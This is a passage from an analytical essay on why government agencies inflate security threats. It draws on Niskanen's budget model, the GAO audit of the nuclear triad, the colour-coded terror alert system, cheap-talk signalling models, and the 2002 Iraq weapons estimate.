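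This answers Niskanen well on costs, but it only partly answers the worry about threats. Both models assume that the sponsor knows how much protection is worth to it and lacks information only about the cost. In national security, the sponsor also depends on the bureau, or on bodies close to it, to learn how much danger there is. If the bureau can persuade Miller and Moe's careful committee that a is 12 when it is really 10, the committee will buy three units for 18. The bureau's budget still grows by half, so it still has an incentive to exaggerate. But a sponsor that monitors costs well loses much less from being wrong about the threat than Niskanen's passive sponsor does. In this example the three units are worth 21, so the committee still comes out ahead.

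Whether real legislatures are passive depends on who sits on their committees. Niskanen argued that committees attract members who want more of a service than the legislature as a whole does, and that these committees can make other legislators choose between a large programme and none. Miller and Moe replied that most studies of budgeting had found appropriations committees frugal. They added that if committees do overspend, the legislature is to blame for organising itself that way.

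Niskanen's description seems more accurate for defence. The Cato Institute chapter on the causes of threat inflation says that members of Congress typically join the defence committees because their constituencies have a base or a weapons factory. They rarely question the threats that justify one another's projects, and when they challenge the executive's view of a danger, they usually argue that it isn't alarming enough. The chapter adds that members become more willing to question one another's claims when budgets shrink, because they then compete for what is left.

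### What officials want

A different objection is that officials may not want large budgets. Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, noticed that Niskanen used "budget" for both the money a bureau spends on its own operations and the money that passes through its programmes. In defence, an office that oversees a billion-dollar missile contract may hand nearly all of the money to the manufacturer, and its staff may get little from it except more work and blame if the missile fails.

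Dunleavy later developed an alternative, the bureau-shaping model. He argued that senior officials care most about the status and quality of their work. They would rather advise ministers from a small, elite office than run a large organisation, so they will accept cuts and hand routine work to others. *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000) used interviews with 77 serving and retired senior officials to test this against a British reform that began in 1988 and moved much of the government's routine work into separate agencies.

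The interviews did not fit the model well. Politicians, rather than officials, had played the main part in creating the agencies. Some officials enjoyed management, and senior officials did more of it after the reform, not less. Marsh and colleagues still thought the model a significant improvement on budget maximisation. They discuss an obvious weakness of their method, which is that people may misremember or misreport why they acted as they did.

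Bureau-shaping changes the reward for inflating a threat but probably doesn't remove it. Officials who want interesting work near the centre of power benefit when their subject seems important, even if they don't want to manage a bigger staff. An analyst gains status, for example, when their topic comes up at the president's daily briefing. But a bureau-shaper would have less reason than a budget-maximiser to exaggerate a threat that would bring mostly routine work, such as guarding more buildings.

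Direct tests of Niskanen's theory are rare and not very favourable to it. He suggested comparing public bodies with private firms that do the same work, but admitted that this would be hardest for a sole producer such as the Department of Defense. Miller and Moe cite several studies from the 1970s that found public suppliers relatively inefficient. This fits the theory, but bad management could also explain it, and it does not show that bureaus produce too much. In 1989 the economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap looked for a link between the growth of US federal agencies and the salaries of their staff, and found little. That counts against salary as a reason for officials to want a larger budget, but not against power or reputation, which Niskanen also listed.

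### The audit of the nuclear triad

The theory predicts that threat estimates used to justify spending tend to be too high. One of the better tests came from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. In April 1990 a House committee asked it to assess three presidents' programmes for modernising the nuclear triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarine-launched missiles. The auditors produced eight classified reports in September 1992. Eleanor Chelimsky, who directed the work, presented the main findings to a Senate committee on 10 June 1993.

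In *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*, Chelimsky (1993) explained that her GAO staff compared existing and proposed weapons on seven measures: survivability, delivery performance (accuracy, range and payload), warhead power and reliability, overall system reliability, flexibility, communications, and speed of response. They then checked widely held beliefs about these weapons and the Soviet threat to them against test results and intelligence data. The GAO had found no comparable study by the Department of Defense in at least thirty years.

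Soviet air defences were the clearest case. The Pentagon had justified two new bombers, the B-1B and the B-2, largely by saying these defences were becoming too good for the old B-52. The auditors examined data from 1972 to 1991 and found that the Pentagon had overestimated both how many defences the Soviets had and how well they worked. The Soviets never deployed the defences the B-2 was meant to get past. GAO's *Triad Summary* puts the cost of each B-2 at $2 billion.

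The auditors also looked at the "window of vulnerability", the claim that improved Soviet missiles could destroy America's land-based missiles in their silos. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, wrote in 1981 that under the SALT II arms treaty the Soviets would have been able to strike a "knock-out blow" against them. Chelimsky said that such claims overstated the danger in three ways:

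- They ignored the submarines at sea and the bombers on alert, which could have retaliated with thousands of warheads after an attack on the silos.
- They used only the highest estimates of the accuracy, explosive power and reliability of Soviet missiles, and discounted uncertainties that nobody could have resolved without a nuclear war.
- They ignored the American warning systems, which would have detected the attack and allowed a fairly quick response.

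The second fault is easy to underrate, because each high estimate may be defensible by itself. If Soviet missiles had a one in ten chance of matching the highest estimate for accuracy, and separately the same chance for power and for reliability, they would have a one in a thousand chance of matching all three, assuming the three were independent.

The public claim seems to have exceeded even the worst case. In written answers to senators, published as *Triad Hearing Follow-up*, Chelimsky (1993) explained that her staff had calculated the losses using the Pentagon's own method. They assumed that Soviet warheads would explode at the most damaging height, that none would destroy one another on the way in, and that the United States would fire none of its missiles before the attack was over. Even under these assumptions, more American missiles survived than officials had claimed.

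The Department of Defense objected that old intelligence projections always differ from later ones. Chelimsky replied that honest errors normally include both overestimates and underestimates, whereas these projections were "rarely if ever understated". The reply is fair but incomplete, because forecasts of the same rival by the same agencies are not independent. A single mistaken assumption, for instance about the strength of the Soviet economy, could have pushed many of them up together.

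After the hearing, Caspar Weinberger, who had been secretary of defence for most of the 1980s, said that "you should always use a worst-case analysis in this business" because the country could not risk being wrong (Hafemeister, 1997, *Reflections on the GAO Report on the Nuclear Triad*). Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on the hearing as a Senate staff member, asked how Congress was supposed to know what to believe if its advisers always assumed the worst.

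Weinberger's answer also fails to explain how the Pentagon rated its own weapons. Someone who plans for the worst should be pessimistic about his own new weapons as well as about the enemy, but the auditors found that the Pentagon underrated the weapons it already had and overrated the ones it wanted to buy. A wish to buy new weapons explains both errors. Critics had called the B-52 obsolete when its airframe had used up only about half of its expected life. For the B-1B, officials published how visible the aircraft was to radar from the front, but not from the sides or the rear, where it was much more visible. Accuracy figures for the Peacekeeper, a new land-based missile, came from fewer than 25 test launches.

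It is less clear whose wish it was. The Pentagon's main case to Congress for the two bombers came from an October 1981 study by the Air Force and the office of the secretary of defence. According to Chelimsky's answers, that study took its figures from official assessments agreed among the intelligence agencies, so the Air Force did not simply invent its figures for Soviet air defences. The Cato Institute chapter suggests how a military service's interests might affect such assessments. Military analysts may persuade civilian ones, and an intelligence agency may compromise to avoid being the only one to disagree, or may adjust to a president who has already accepted the military view. These explanations are plausible, but the audit did not test them.

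Warnings about the navy's submarines further complicate the budget explanation. Officials said the Soviets might soon find a way to detect the submarines, but the auditors found no evidence for this. Navy officials had little reason to spread such a claim about their own best weapon. It was more useful to supporters of new bombers and land-based missiles, who, Chelimsky noted, often used the supposed danger to submarines to justify spending on those weapons.

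Outsiders cannot check the audit's calculations because the full reports are classified, and the Pentagon accepted some findings only in part. An audit agency also has an incentive to find fault, because that is how it justifies its budget. But the auditors had access to test data that few critics see, and the George H. W. Bush administration made several cuts that matched recommendations in their early drafts.

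### Counting terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Department of Justice had strong reason to show that it was catching terrorists. It published the number of terrorism-related convictions in its annual performance report. That number measures the department's work, but readers are also likely to take it as a sign of how many terrorists there are.

The GAO checked these figures in January 2003. Federal prosecutors had reported 288 terrorism-related convictions for fiscal year 2002, and at least 132 of them, about 46 per cent, were misclassified. The auditors could not confirm that the other 156 were classified correctly, and they blamed weak oversight and poor internal checks. All the errors they counted made the total too high, partly because a review of cases already labelled as terrorism cannot find those that prosecutors failed to label.

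In a broader audit in February 2007, the department's own Inspector General tested 26 terrorism statistics from different parts of the department and found that only two were accurate. Some of the others were too high and some too low. The figures from the office that supports federal prosecutors were mostly too high, because they included immigration, marriage fraud and drug cases with no evident link to terrorism. The office defended counting some of these cases, saying they came from operations meant to prevent terrorism, such as checks on the immigration papers of airport workers.

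The 2007 audit found errors in both directions, which careless record-keeping explains better than a budget motive does, so it does not suggest that the whole department inflated its numbers. Still, the prosecutors' figures tended to be too high, and the dispute about airport workers shows how this can happen without any false entry. An official deciding whether a doubtful case counts as terrorism gains something by saying yes, and probably nobody will complain.

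### When the danger fades

According to the Cato Institute chapter, security organisations look for new enemies when an old danger fades. They are selective, because each organisation trains and promotes people for a particular kind of work. Its leaders will emphasise threats that call for that work and neglect threats that would make other people more important. The US Army has struggled with counterinsurgency, for example, and the chapter says that the Drug Enforcement Administration exists because the Federal Bureau of Investigation was reluctant to chase drug criminals. If this is right, the same incentive leads organisations to inflate some threats and neglect others.

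*The Volunteers*, published by the sociologist David Sills in 1957, is the best-known study of an organisation replacing its mission. It examined volunteers at the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that raised money through its March of Dimes campaign to fight polio. In 1955 Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which the foundation had paid for, proved effective. Sills thought the foundation was likely to find another purpose, because its members valued the organisation itself as well as the fight against polio. In 1958 it turned to birth defects.

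The foundation celebrated the vaccine and moved its staff and volunteers to another problem instead of continuing to exaggerate polio, although people often cite this case to show that organisations never give up. An organisation that can change its mission has less to lose by admitting that the old danger is over, so it may sometimes estimate threats more honestly. The risk is that it chooses the next danger because it suits its existing staff, rather than because it is the most serious.

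The B-2 bomber shows how hard it is to tell a useful new mission from an excuse to keep a program going. The Air Force designed it to attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons, then proposed a conventional role after the Soviet Union broke up. Chelimsky testified in 1993 that the change would be complex, slow and extremely costly, that the aircraft had not yet proved it could do either job, and that there were alternatives. These objections were reasonable at the time. In 1999 the B-2 flew conventional bombing missions against Yugoslavia, which shows that the new role was real but not that it was worth the money.

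Studies conflict on whether agencies outlive their purpose. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 US government organisations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. His 1976 book, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, is the usual source for the view that agencies almost never die. But David Lewis found in 2002 that 62 per cent of the federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997. The samples differ because many of Kaufman's organisations had already survived their early years by 1923, while Lewis counted every agency from its creation, including those that soon failed.

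Lewis also found that agencies were more likely to end when their political opponents took power. An agency can therefore be abolished even though it has done nothing wrong and the problem it deals with remains, or survive because it has political allies. Neither study measured whether agencies that exaggerated their problem lasted longer, so neither tests the theory of threat inflation.

### The budget after the Cold War

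The end of the Cold War was a harder test for the theory, because the main danger that had justified American defence spending disappeared within a few years. Defence spending fell, although a strong version of the theory would predict that the Pentagon would find new threats and keep its money. According to federal budget figures, spending fell by about a third after inflation between the mid-1980s and 1998, and its share of national income fell from about 6 per cent to about 3. Spending on new weapons fell by around two-thirds. President Bush cut the planned number of B-2s from 75 to 20 and cancelled two programmes for land-based missiles.

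Not all senior officers resisted cuts. Colin Powell, then the country's highest-ranking officer, drew up a plan to reduce the forces by about a quarter. In a 1991 interview, he said he was "running out of demons" and had only Fidel Castro and Kim Il Sung left. An officer who thought only of his budget would be unlikely to say that in public. Powell may also have calculated that a planned reduction would prevent a deeper one, which would protect the institution without inflating any threat.

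A weaker version of the theory, that spending falls more slowly and less far than the danger does, is easier to defend. In 1998 the United States was still spending roughly as much on defense, after inflation, as it had in the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union was a formidable rival. From 1993 the Pentagon planned its forces for two regional wars at nearly the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the likely enemies. These wars called for the same kinds of divisions, fighter squadrons and aircraft carriers that it already had, as one would expect from the Cato chapter's argument. But both governments were hostile, and Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990. The chance of two wars at once was debatable, and nobody can say with much confidence what the right budget would have been.

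The timing also weakens the test. The budget began to fall in the mid-1980s, several years before the Soviet Union collapsed, and mostly because Congress was worried about the deficit. In Niskanen's terms, the sponsor had found other uses for its money, and no threat estimate could fully offset that.

Congress could see for itself in the 1990s, without a classified briefing, that the Soviet Union had broken up, and this seems to have mattered most. In 1981 it had to decide whether Soviet radars and interceptors could stop a B-52, and most of what it knew came from the department that wanted to build the bomber's replacement. The incentive to exaggerate was present both times, but in 1981 Congress had a much harder time finding out that the threat was smaller than the estimates implied.

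## How fear of blame raises warnings and keeps them raised

An official with no interest in a larger budget may still warn too often, because people usually punish a missed warning more harshly than a false alarm. He can be honest about the evidence and still sound the alarm on very little of it.

### When it pays to warn

Suppose an official thinks a danger is real with probability p and has to decide whether to warn the public. If he warns and nothing happens, his penalty is F, in complaints, ridicule or lost credibility. If he stays silent and the danger arrives, his penalty is M, perhaps the loss of his career. Assume for simplicity that he faces no penalty when he turns out to be right. His expected penalty is then (1 − p)F if he warns and pM if he stays silent, so he does better to warn when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M).

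If a missed warning and a false alarm would harm an official equally, he should warn only when the danger is more likely than not. If a missed warning would harm him 99 times as much, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. About 99 in 100 warnings given at exactly that level would be false alarms, even if he judged and reported the evidence accurately. The warnings could still mislead people, since most will assume that an official warning means the danger is much more likely than 1 per cent. AI companies face the same problem when they give a model a high risk rating as a precaution.

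A low threshold can be reasonable. Missing a nuclear attack would do society far more than 99 times as much harm as an ordinary false alarm, so society might want to hear about a risk well below 1 per cent. The problem arises when the harm to the official differs from the harm to society. Suppose a false alarm does society harm F and a missed warning does only nine times as much, which gives a threshold of 10 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, warning would do society about twice as much harm on average as silence (0.95F against 0.45F), but an official with a threshold of 1 per cent would warn anyway.

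The official's F may be close to zero, because it is hard to show that a security measure was unnecessary. In *Public opinion as a driver of the national security state*, the political scientist John Mueller (2023) cites the journalist James Fallows, who wrote of counterterrorism that "the political incentives here work only one way". A politician who wanted more security can say that the measures worked if no attack comes, and that they didn't go far enough if one does. A politician who wanted less can never prove that he was right, and he will be blamed for any later attack.

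But Mueller also thinks that officials overestimate M. He asks who has lost a job over a terrorist attack, and notes that George W. Bush's approval ratings soared after 11 September. American officials seem to have survived politically after the attacks at Fort Hood, San Bernardino and Orlando, and so do European officials after the attacks in London, Paris and Brussels. Britain, Canada and Australia spend less than half as much on homeland security as the United States, relative to their size, and their politicians don't appear to suffer for it.

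This is a useful correction, although Mueller's examples are better evidence about political leaders than about the analysts and middle-ranking officials under them. In any case, the threshold depends on the punishment officials expect, which may be much worse than what they would get. Barack Obama often reminded his staff that terrorism killed fewer Americans than falls in bathtubs did, but his advisers reportedly fought to keep him from saying so publicly because they feared he would seem insensitive.

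### Worst cases as insurance

Analysts can reason in the same way without thinking about their careers. According to Garthoff, the American estimators who leaned towards the worst case during the Cold War thought an underestimate could bring disaster and defeat, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". Nobody directly asked whether the country should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Garthoff says this was a question for policymakers, but intelligence officers sometimes answered it for them by hedging.

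The result was a series of warnings that were hard to refute. Between 1946 and 1952 the agencies repeatedly described what the Soviet Union could do in a war that might come in a year and a half or two years, without estimating how likely the war was. They kept moving the date later as the years passed. In December 1950, during the Korean War, they wrote that they could not disregard the possibility that Soviet leaders had already decided on a general war, which was true but would have been true in almost any year. In January 1952 they finally judged, cautiously, that the Soviets were unlikely to start a global war deliberately that year.

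In April 1950 the CIA had judged, more reassuringly, that the Soviets would not necessarily attack even if they had 200 atomic bombs. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau all dissented, and two months later the CIA gave way under pressure. Garthoff calls the original judgement sensible. But if war had come, the CIA would have been the only one of these agencies to have played down the risk.

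Garthoff objects mainly to the idea of insurance itself. A homeowner who buys too much fire insurance wastes money, but he doesn't make a fire more likely. The estimators similarly treated Soviet forces and intentions as fixed facts to be discovered. They rarely considered that the Soviets might be reacting to the United States, and that American estimates could enlarge the Soviet threat by shaping American forces. If the estimates had this effect, F was much larger for society than the estimators believed.

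It is hard to say how often this happened. The Soviet Union levelled off at 209 ICBM launchers between 1963 and 1965, while the United States was building far more. The Soviet force then grew to 1,450 in 1971. The timing fits Garthoff's argument, but Soviet leaders may have wanted a force of that size anyway and been waiting for a better missile.

### An alert level that never fell below yellow

The same incentives are easier to see in the Homeland Security Advisory System, a public warning system that US President Bush created in March 2002. It had five levels of terrorist threat: green for low, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. The directive, in GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, made the system binding on the federal executive branch and voluntary for everyone else.

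To set the level, officials had to judge whether a threat was credible, corroborated, specific, imminent and grave, according to DVIDS's *Bush Creates Homeland Security Advisory System*, a military news report. The directive, which Scoop reprinted, defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity, so orange could mean a fairly likely small attack or a very unlikely large one. A blog post from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, criticises threat indicators for confusing likelihood with effect in this way. This confusion also made the level almost impossible to test, since a month without an attack was consistent with either meaning.

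The US terrorism threat level changed 17 times in eight years and reached red once, but it never fell to blue or green, the two levels below "elevated", according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level*. A warning that never drops below "elevated" tells people very little. SIPRI goes too far, though, in calling a permanently higher-than-average threat a mathematical impossibility, because "elevated" could have meant higher than before September 2001.

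Part of the reason dates from the first day, 12 March 2002, when official guidance in the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2002) stated that the nation would "remain at risk for the foreseeable future". This more or less ruled out green, but not blue, which stood for a "general risk" of attack and would have suited the guidance quite well.

The threshold formula suggests why nobody chose blue. An official would have had to approve the reduction, and after an attack everyone would have known who it was. If wrongly lowering the level would have harmed that official 199 times as much as needlessly keeping it up, he would have waited until the risk was below 0.5 per cent. He could also expect little thanks for lowering it. Mother Jones (2006) reported that political scientists at Columbia University had found that increases in the alert level always led the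 news on the three main television networks, while decreases got much less attention. An official asked to declare the end of an AI emergency would face a similar choice.

Orange alerts cost much more than yellow ones. States and cities did not have to respond to an orange alert, but many tightened security anyway, and their officials complained about the cost. They had a reason to press for a return to yellow, and the level always did return. Fewer people had a reason to object to yellow. This is an inference from the pattern, but it explains why the level could come down from orange yet stay above blue.

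A task force reviewed the Homeland Security Advisory System in 2009. The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reports that the task force proposed making blue the normal level and lowering any alert within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. According to an extract on Security Debrief, the task force also found that the system had no staff of its own to manage a crisis, and asked for set criteria for issuing alerts. More than a year later, in November 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) page still showed the alert level as yellow for the country and orange for airlines.

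### Who wanted to raise the level

Alerts drew attention to the work of the Department of Homeland Security, but Tom Ridge, its first secretary, said after leaving office that his team had opposed raising the level "more often than not". Government Executive's *Former Homeland Security team resisted raising alert levels* (2005) reports that he told reporters others had been "really aggressive" about raising it. He wanted to correct the impression that his department always wanted to raise the level.

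The department shared the decision to raise the level with a council of senior officials and the president. The council made a recommendation, and the level rose if the president agreed. Salon (2005) lists the attorney general, the secretaries of defence and state, and the heads of the FBI and the CIA among the council's members.

The best-known dispute came just before the presidential election of 2004. On Friday 29 October, Al Jazeera broadcast a video in which Osama bin Laden criticised Bush and threatened the United States. In an excerpt from his memoir, *The Test of Our Times*, Ridge (2009) describes a videoconference the next day. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, strongly urged an increase, and Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defence, supported him, but nobody in Ridge's department did. Bin Laden and his deputy had issued nearly twenty tapes since September 2001, and the department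 knew of no other intelligence pointing to an attack. Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, sided with Ridge. The council could not recommend a change without a consensus, and by the following day the proposal had been dropped.

Ridge wrote that he had wondered, "Is this about security or politics?" When the book came out, he said he was not second-guessing his colleagues, and Rumsfeld's spokesman called the accusation "nonsense", according to ABC News' *Ridge backpedals on pressure to raise terror alert level*. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush's homeland security secretary speaks out on terror alerts* reported that Frances Townsend, Bush's former homeland security adviser, also denied that politics had played any part. Ridge's account cannot settle the question, because it is his own memory of a meeting and he comes off well in it.

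Ridge's account of who bore the burden of alerts is more useful, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. His department dealt every day with governors, mayors and police chiefs, who told him that "every time you go to orange, our budget goes to red". It also had to explain each alert to the public. Ashcroft and Rumsfeld bore little of this burden, but they might have shared the blame for an attack. With a lower F and a similar M, they would have had a lower threshold even if all three men had read the intelligence the same way.

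The consensus rule let the most reluctant member veto a warning, which in this case prevented a weak one. But if lowering the warning level also required consensus, one anxious member could have kept it raised.

Ridge was also reprimanded for reassuring the public. Shortly before one Memorial Day, he told the press that nothing new justified a higher level. Later that day Ashcroft announced that Al Qaeda's plans for a massive attack were about 90 per cent complete. Ridge's intelligence staff thought this was overstated, and no such attack took place. At the next morning's meeting in the Oval Office, the president told Ridge bluntly that he had undermined Ashcroft.

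### Warnings and the president's approval

If warnings make a president more popular, a false alarm could benefit the people around him. F would then be negative, and they would gain by warning however small the risk. In 2004 Robb Willer, a graduate student in sociology at Cornell, published a study that many people took as evidence that warnings raise approval. He compared government terror warnings reported in The Washington Post from February 2001 to May 2004 with Gallup polls, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004). The study covered 26 warnings and 131 polls. The warnings included any federal report of an increased threat as well as changes of colour. An Associated Press item in The New York Sun's *Election Desk* says Willer found a consistent rise in approval after warnings but could not measure how long it lasted.

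The study measured whether presidential approval tended to be higher after a warning. It could not show that anyone had issued a warning to raise approval, and it only weakly supports the claim that the warnings caused the rise, because other events happened at the same time. In March 2003, for example, the alert level went to orange as the invasion of Iraq began, and the start of a war often raises a president's approval.

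*The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election* (Davis and Silver, 2004) found no such effect over the same period, using two national surveys and a series of surveys in Michigan. Orange alerts generally made people more concerned about another attack but did not affect their approval of Bush. The people most worried about terrorism were more likely than others to approve of him soon after September 2001, but less likely to by the spring of 2004.

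Whitaker's 2012 dissertation, *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals*, suggests one way Willer's pattern could have arisen. Whitaker found that warnings were more common when the president's approval was low, and that news coverage of the administration became more favourable after them. He concluded that strategic considerations had influenced their timing. But if warnings tended to come at low points, approval might have recovered somewhat afterwards without them. In his experiments, people's reactions to news about terrorist threats were unrelated to whether they approved of the president.

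A later experiment by Willer and Adams (2008), *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates*, avoids the problem of timing. They randomly assigned 1,282 Americans to read either two ordinary news articles or the same two and a third about an imminent Al Qaeda attack. The third article increased concern about homeland security but did not change which candidate people preferred overall. Among moderates, about 40 per cent of the sample, it reduced support for John McCain, the candidate from Bush's party. One article in an internet survey is much weaker than a national alert, and neither candidate was the sitting president. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that warnings reliably help the party in power.

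Warnings may also protect leaders from blame. According to Vanderbilt University (2009), Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister found that people who felt under terrorist threat blamed Bush less for policy failures, including lapses in homeland security. Officials who expected this would have had another reason to warn, besides any gain in the polls.

### Whether people stop listening

Repeated false alarms would carry their own penalty if they led people to ignore later warnings, but the evidence on terrorism is thin and doesn't clearly show that they do. Ridge worried about "alert fatigue", and the Heritage Foundation says that constant yellow and orange warnings desensitised the public. However, Davis and Silver found that orange alerts were still raising concern in surveys that ran to mid-2004, after several national alerts. Mueller reports that about 40 per cent of Americans worried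 at the end of 2001 that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism, and that roughly as many did in 2021, long after officials had stopped predicting imminent attacks.

These surveys measure worry, though, and an anxious person may still do nothing when the alert level rises. In August 2004, an alert named the New York Stock Exchange as a target. Ridge notes that attendance on the exchange floor the next day was higher than on the same day a year earlier. He took this as a sign of courage, but it could equally have been indifference.

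Weather warnings provide better evidence, because they are frequent and everyone can see whether the storm arrives. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of recent false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. However, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuation orders but missed the state. They reported in 1998 that the false alarms had little influence on whether people would leave next time. Warning fatigue therefore occurs in some settings but is not inevitable. It may develop more slowly with terrorism, because the public can seldom tell a false alarm from an alert that prevented an attack.

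Even where warning fatigue is real, it restrains an official only if he expects it to harm him. It does the most harm to people who ignore a later warning that turns out to be true, and by then someone else may be in charge. Ridge's department had some reason to care about fatigue, since it would also have to issue the next alert.

One remedy is to make each alert narrower. The August 2004 alert followed the capture of computer files showing that Al Qaeda had studied particular financial buildings. The files were about three years old, but the department believed the targets were still at risk. It raised the level only for the financial sector in parts of New York, Newark and Washington, so the rest of the country did not have to pay for extra security. But minutes before Ridge went on television to announce the alert, the White House asked for a sentence crediting "the president's leadership",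 and he read it out. The Democrats had just nominated John Kerry, and critics dismissed the alert as a campaign trick. Ridge later said he regretted reading the sentence.

### Alerts with an end date

Janet Napolitano, Obama's secretary of homeland security, announced in January 2011 that the department would drop the colour-coded alert levels. The National Terrorism Advisory System, which has no permanent alert level, replaced them that April. The department issues an alert when it has credible information about a threat, says what it can about the threat, and gives the alert an expiry date. SIPRI considers the new system less prone to threat inflation, though still open to political manipulation.

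The expiry date matters more than the loss of the colours. Under the old system, a warning stayed up until someone took responsibility for lowering it, whereas an alert now lapses unless someone reissues it. Officials can still fear being blamed for letting an alert lapse the day before an attack. In December 2015 the department added the bulletin, a milder notice for general trends that did not justify an alert. Bulletins expire too, but through 2016 and 2017 the department replaced each one as it ran out.

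## How secrecy and politics keep exaggerated claims from being checked

The incentives to exaggerate are easy to see. Members of Congress in 1960 knew that the Air Force wanted more missiles, and most voters could have guessed it. They could have discounted its warnings accordingly, and the Air Force would then have gained nothing by exaggerating. A well-known economic model suggests that this kind of discounting works better than one might expect, and helps identify when it fails.

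### What a biased expert can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models an expert who advises a decision-maker but wants a somewhat different decision. The expert can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check it. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a simple version that is easy to apply to threats.

Suppose the true size of a danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A legislature wants its spending to match the danger, and its loss is the square of the difference. An agency knows the true size but wants spending to exceed it by a fixed bias of 0.1, and its loss is the square of the difference between actual spending and that higher target.

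An agency that wants spending to be 0.1 above the level of danger cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the legislature believed every number, the agency would report a danger of 0.5 as 0.6. If the legislature learned to subtract 0.1, the agency would report 0.7, and so on. Vague reports can remain credible because they make small exaggerations impossible. With this bias, the most the agency can convey is whether the danger is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The legislature spends 0.15 when it hears "low" and 0.65 when it hears "high", the midpoint of each range. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the agency would like spending of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two reports. At 0.2 it would like 0.3, so it reports "low", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

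The cut-off between the two messages is 0.5 minus twice the agency's bias. A third message would work only if the bias were below about 0.083. If the bias is above 0.25, even two messages don't work, and the legislature does best to ignore whatever the agency says.

The legislature hears "high" 70 per cent of the time and "low" 30 per cent, so its spending averages 0.5, which matches the average danger. But it can't tell a danger of 0.31 from one of 0.95. This imprecision also hurts the agency, whose average loss is about 0.04, against 0.01 if it could bind itself to tell the truth. An agency that understood this might welcome outside checks, because they would make its more precise warnings believable.

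People seem to be a little more honest than the model assumes. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) describes laboratory experiments in which senders revealed less when their interests diverged from the receivers', as the theory predicts, but still revealed more than predicted.

### When discounting fails

The legislature in the model knows the agency's exact bias. If it wrongly thought the agency had no bias, it would accept each figure and overspend by about 0.1 every time. Voters are often in a similar position. The Cato Institute chapter on the causes of threat inflation argues that most people are rational to stay ignorant about security, because learning about it takes each of them far more effort than it is worth. Most of the information available to them comes from the government or from analysts with ties to it. The exceptions are people whom the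 policy could seriously harm. For example, men who were likely to be drafted and killed in Vietnam became better informed about the war and more likely to oppose it.

An expert can also mislead without saying anything false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with 1981 models by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which experts can withhold evidence but cannot lie. In the simplest of these models, listeners can protect themselves well by being suspicious. If they know that the expert has a test result but don't see it, they can assume that it is unfavourable. Secrecy weakens this protection because outsiders do not know which documents exist, so they can infer little from not seeing them. Secrecy can hide reassuring evidence as well as doubts. Eisenhower, for example, could not mention the U-2 photographs.

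A second expert may help, depending on the direction of his bias. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that, in a model of this kind, consulting two experts in turn is always better than consulting one if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. In American intelligence, the dissents in a National Intelligence Estimate can provide the second opinion, if decision-makers read them.

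### The Iraq estimate and what the public heard

US intelligence agencies wrote their October 2002 estimate on Iraq in about three weeks, after senators asked for one before voting on war. The estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if nobody stopped it, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Most of the agencies thought Iraq had begun rebuilding its nuclear programme around the time UN inspectors left in December 1998. They expected Iraq to need until 2007 to 2009 to make a bomb, or less than a year if it could buy the nuclear material abroad.

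The main physical evidence for a nuclear programme was a set of high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's leading centrifuge specialists, thought they probably were not, though it agreed on other grounds that the programme had resumed. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the claim that the tubes were for centrifuges and the claim that the programme had resumed.

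Kaufmann sets out the technical case against the CIA. Iraq had stopped using that alloy in centrifuges before 1991, and the tubes had a coating that suited rockets but not centrifuges. Iraq had ordered 120,000 of them, far too many for enrichment but a reasonable number for artillery. Even the right tubes would have been only a small part of what Iraq needed to enrich uranium.

The public heard much less doubt. The table compares some official claims with what Kaufmann says the agencies had found by then.

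| Public claim | What the agencies had found |
|---|---|
| The tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs" (Condoleezza Rice, national security adviser, September 2002) | Energy and State Department analysts did not think they were for centrifuges |
| A report that one of the September 11 hijackers had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague was "credible" (Dick Cheney, vice president, September 2002) | The FBI and the CIA had concluded that there was no such meeting |
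| Iraq "possesses biological and chemical weapons" (President Bush, September 2002) | The Defense Intelligence Agency had no reliable information on whether Iraq was making or storing chemical weapons |
| Iraq had sought uranium in Africa (President Bush, January 2003) | The CIA had told the White House that the story was not credible |

The agencies soon moved closer to the president's position on chemical weapons, and the October estimate treated the weapons' existence as a fact. Kaufmann's strongest evidence is that, shortly before Congress voted, the administration published part of the estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents, which stayed secret until July 2003. The public therefore saw the experts' alarming judgments without the disagreements.

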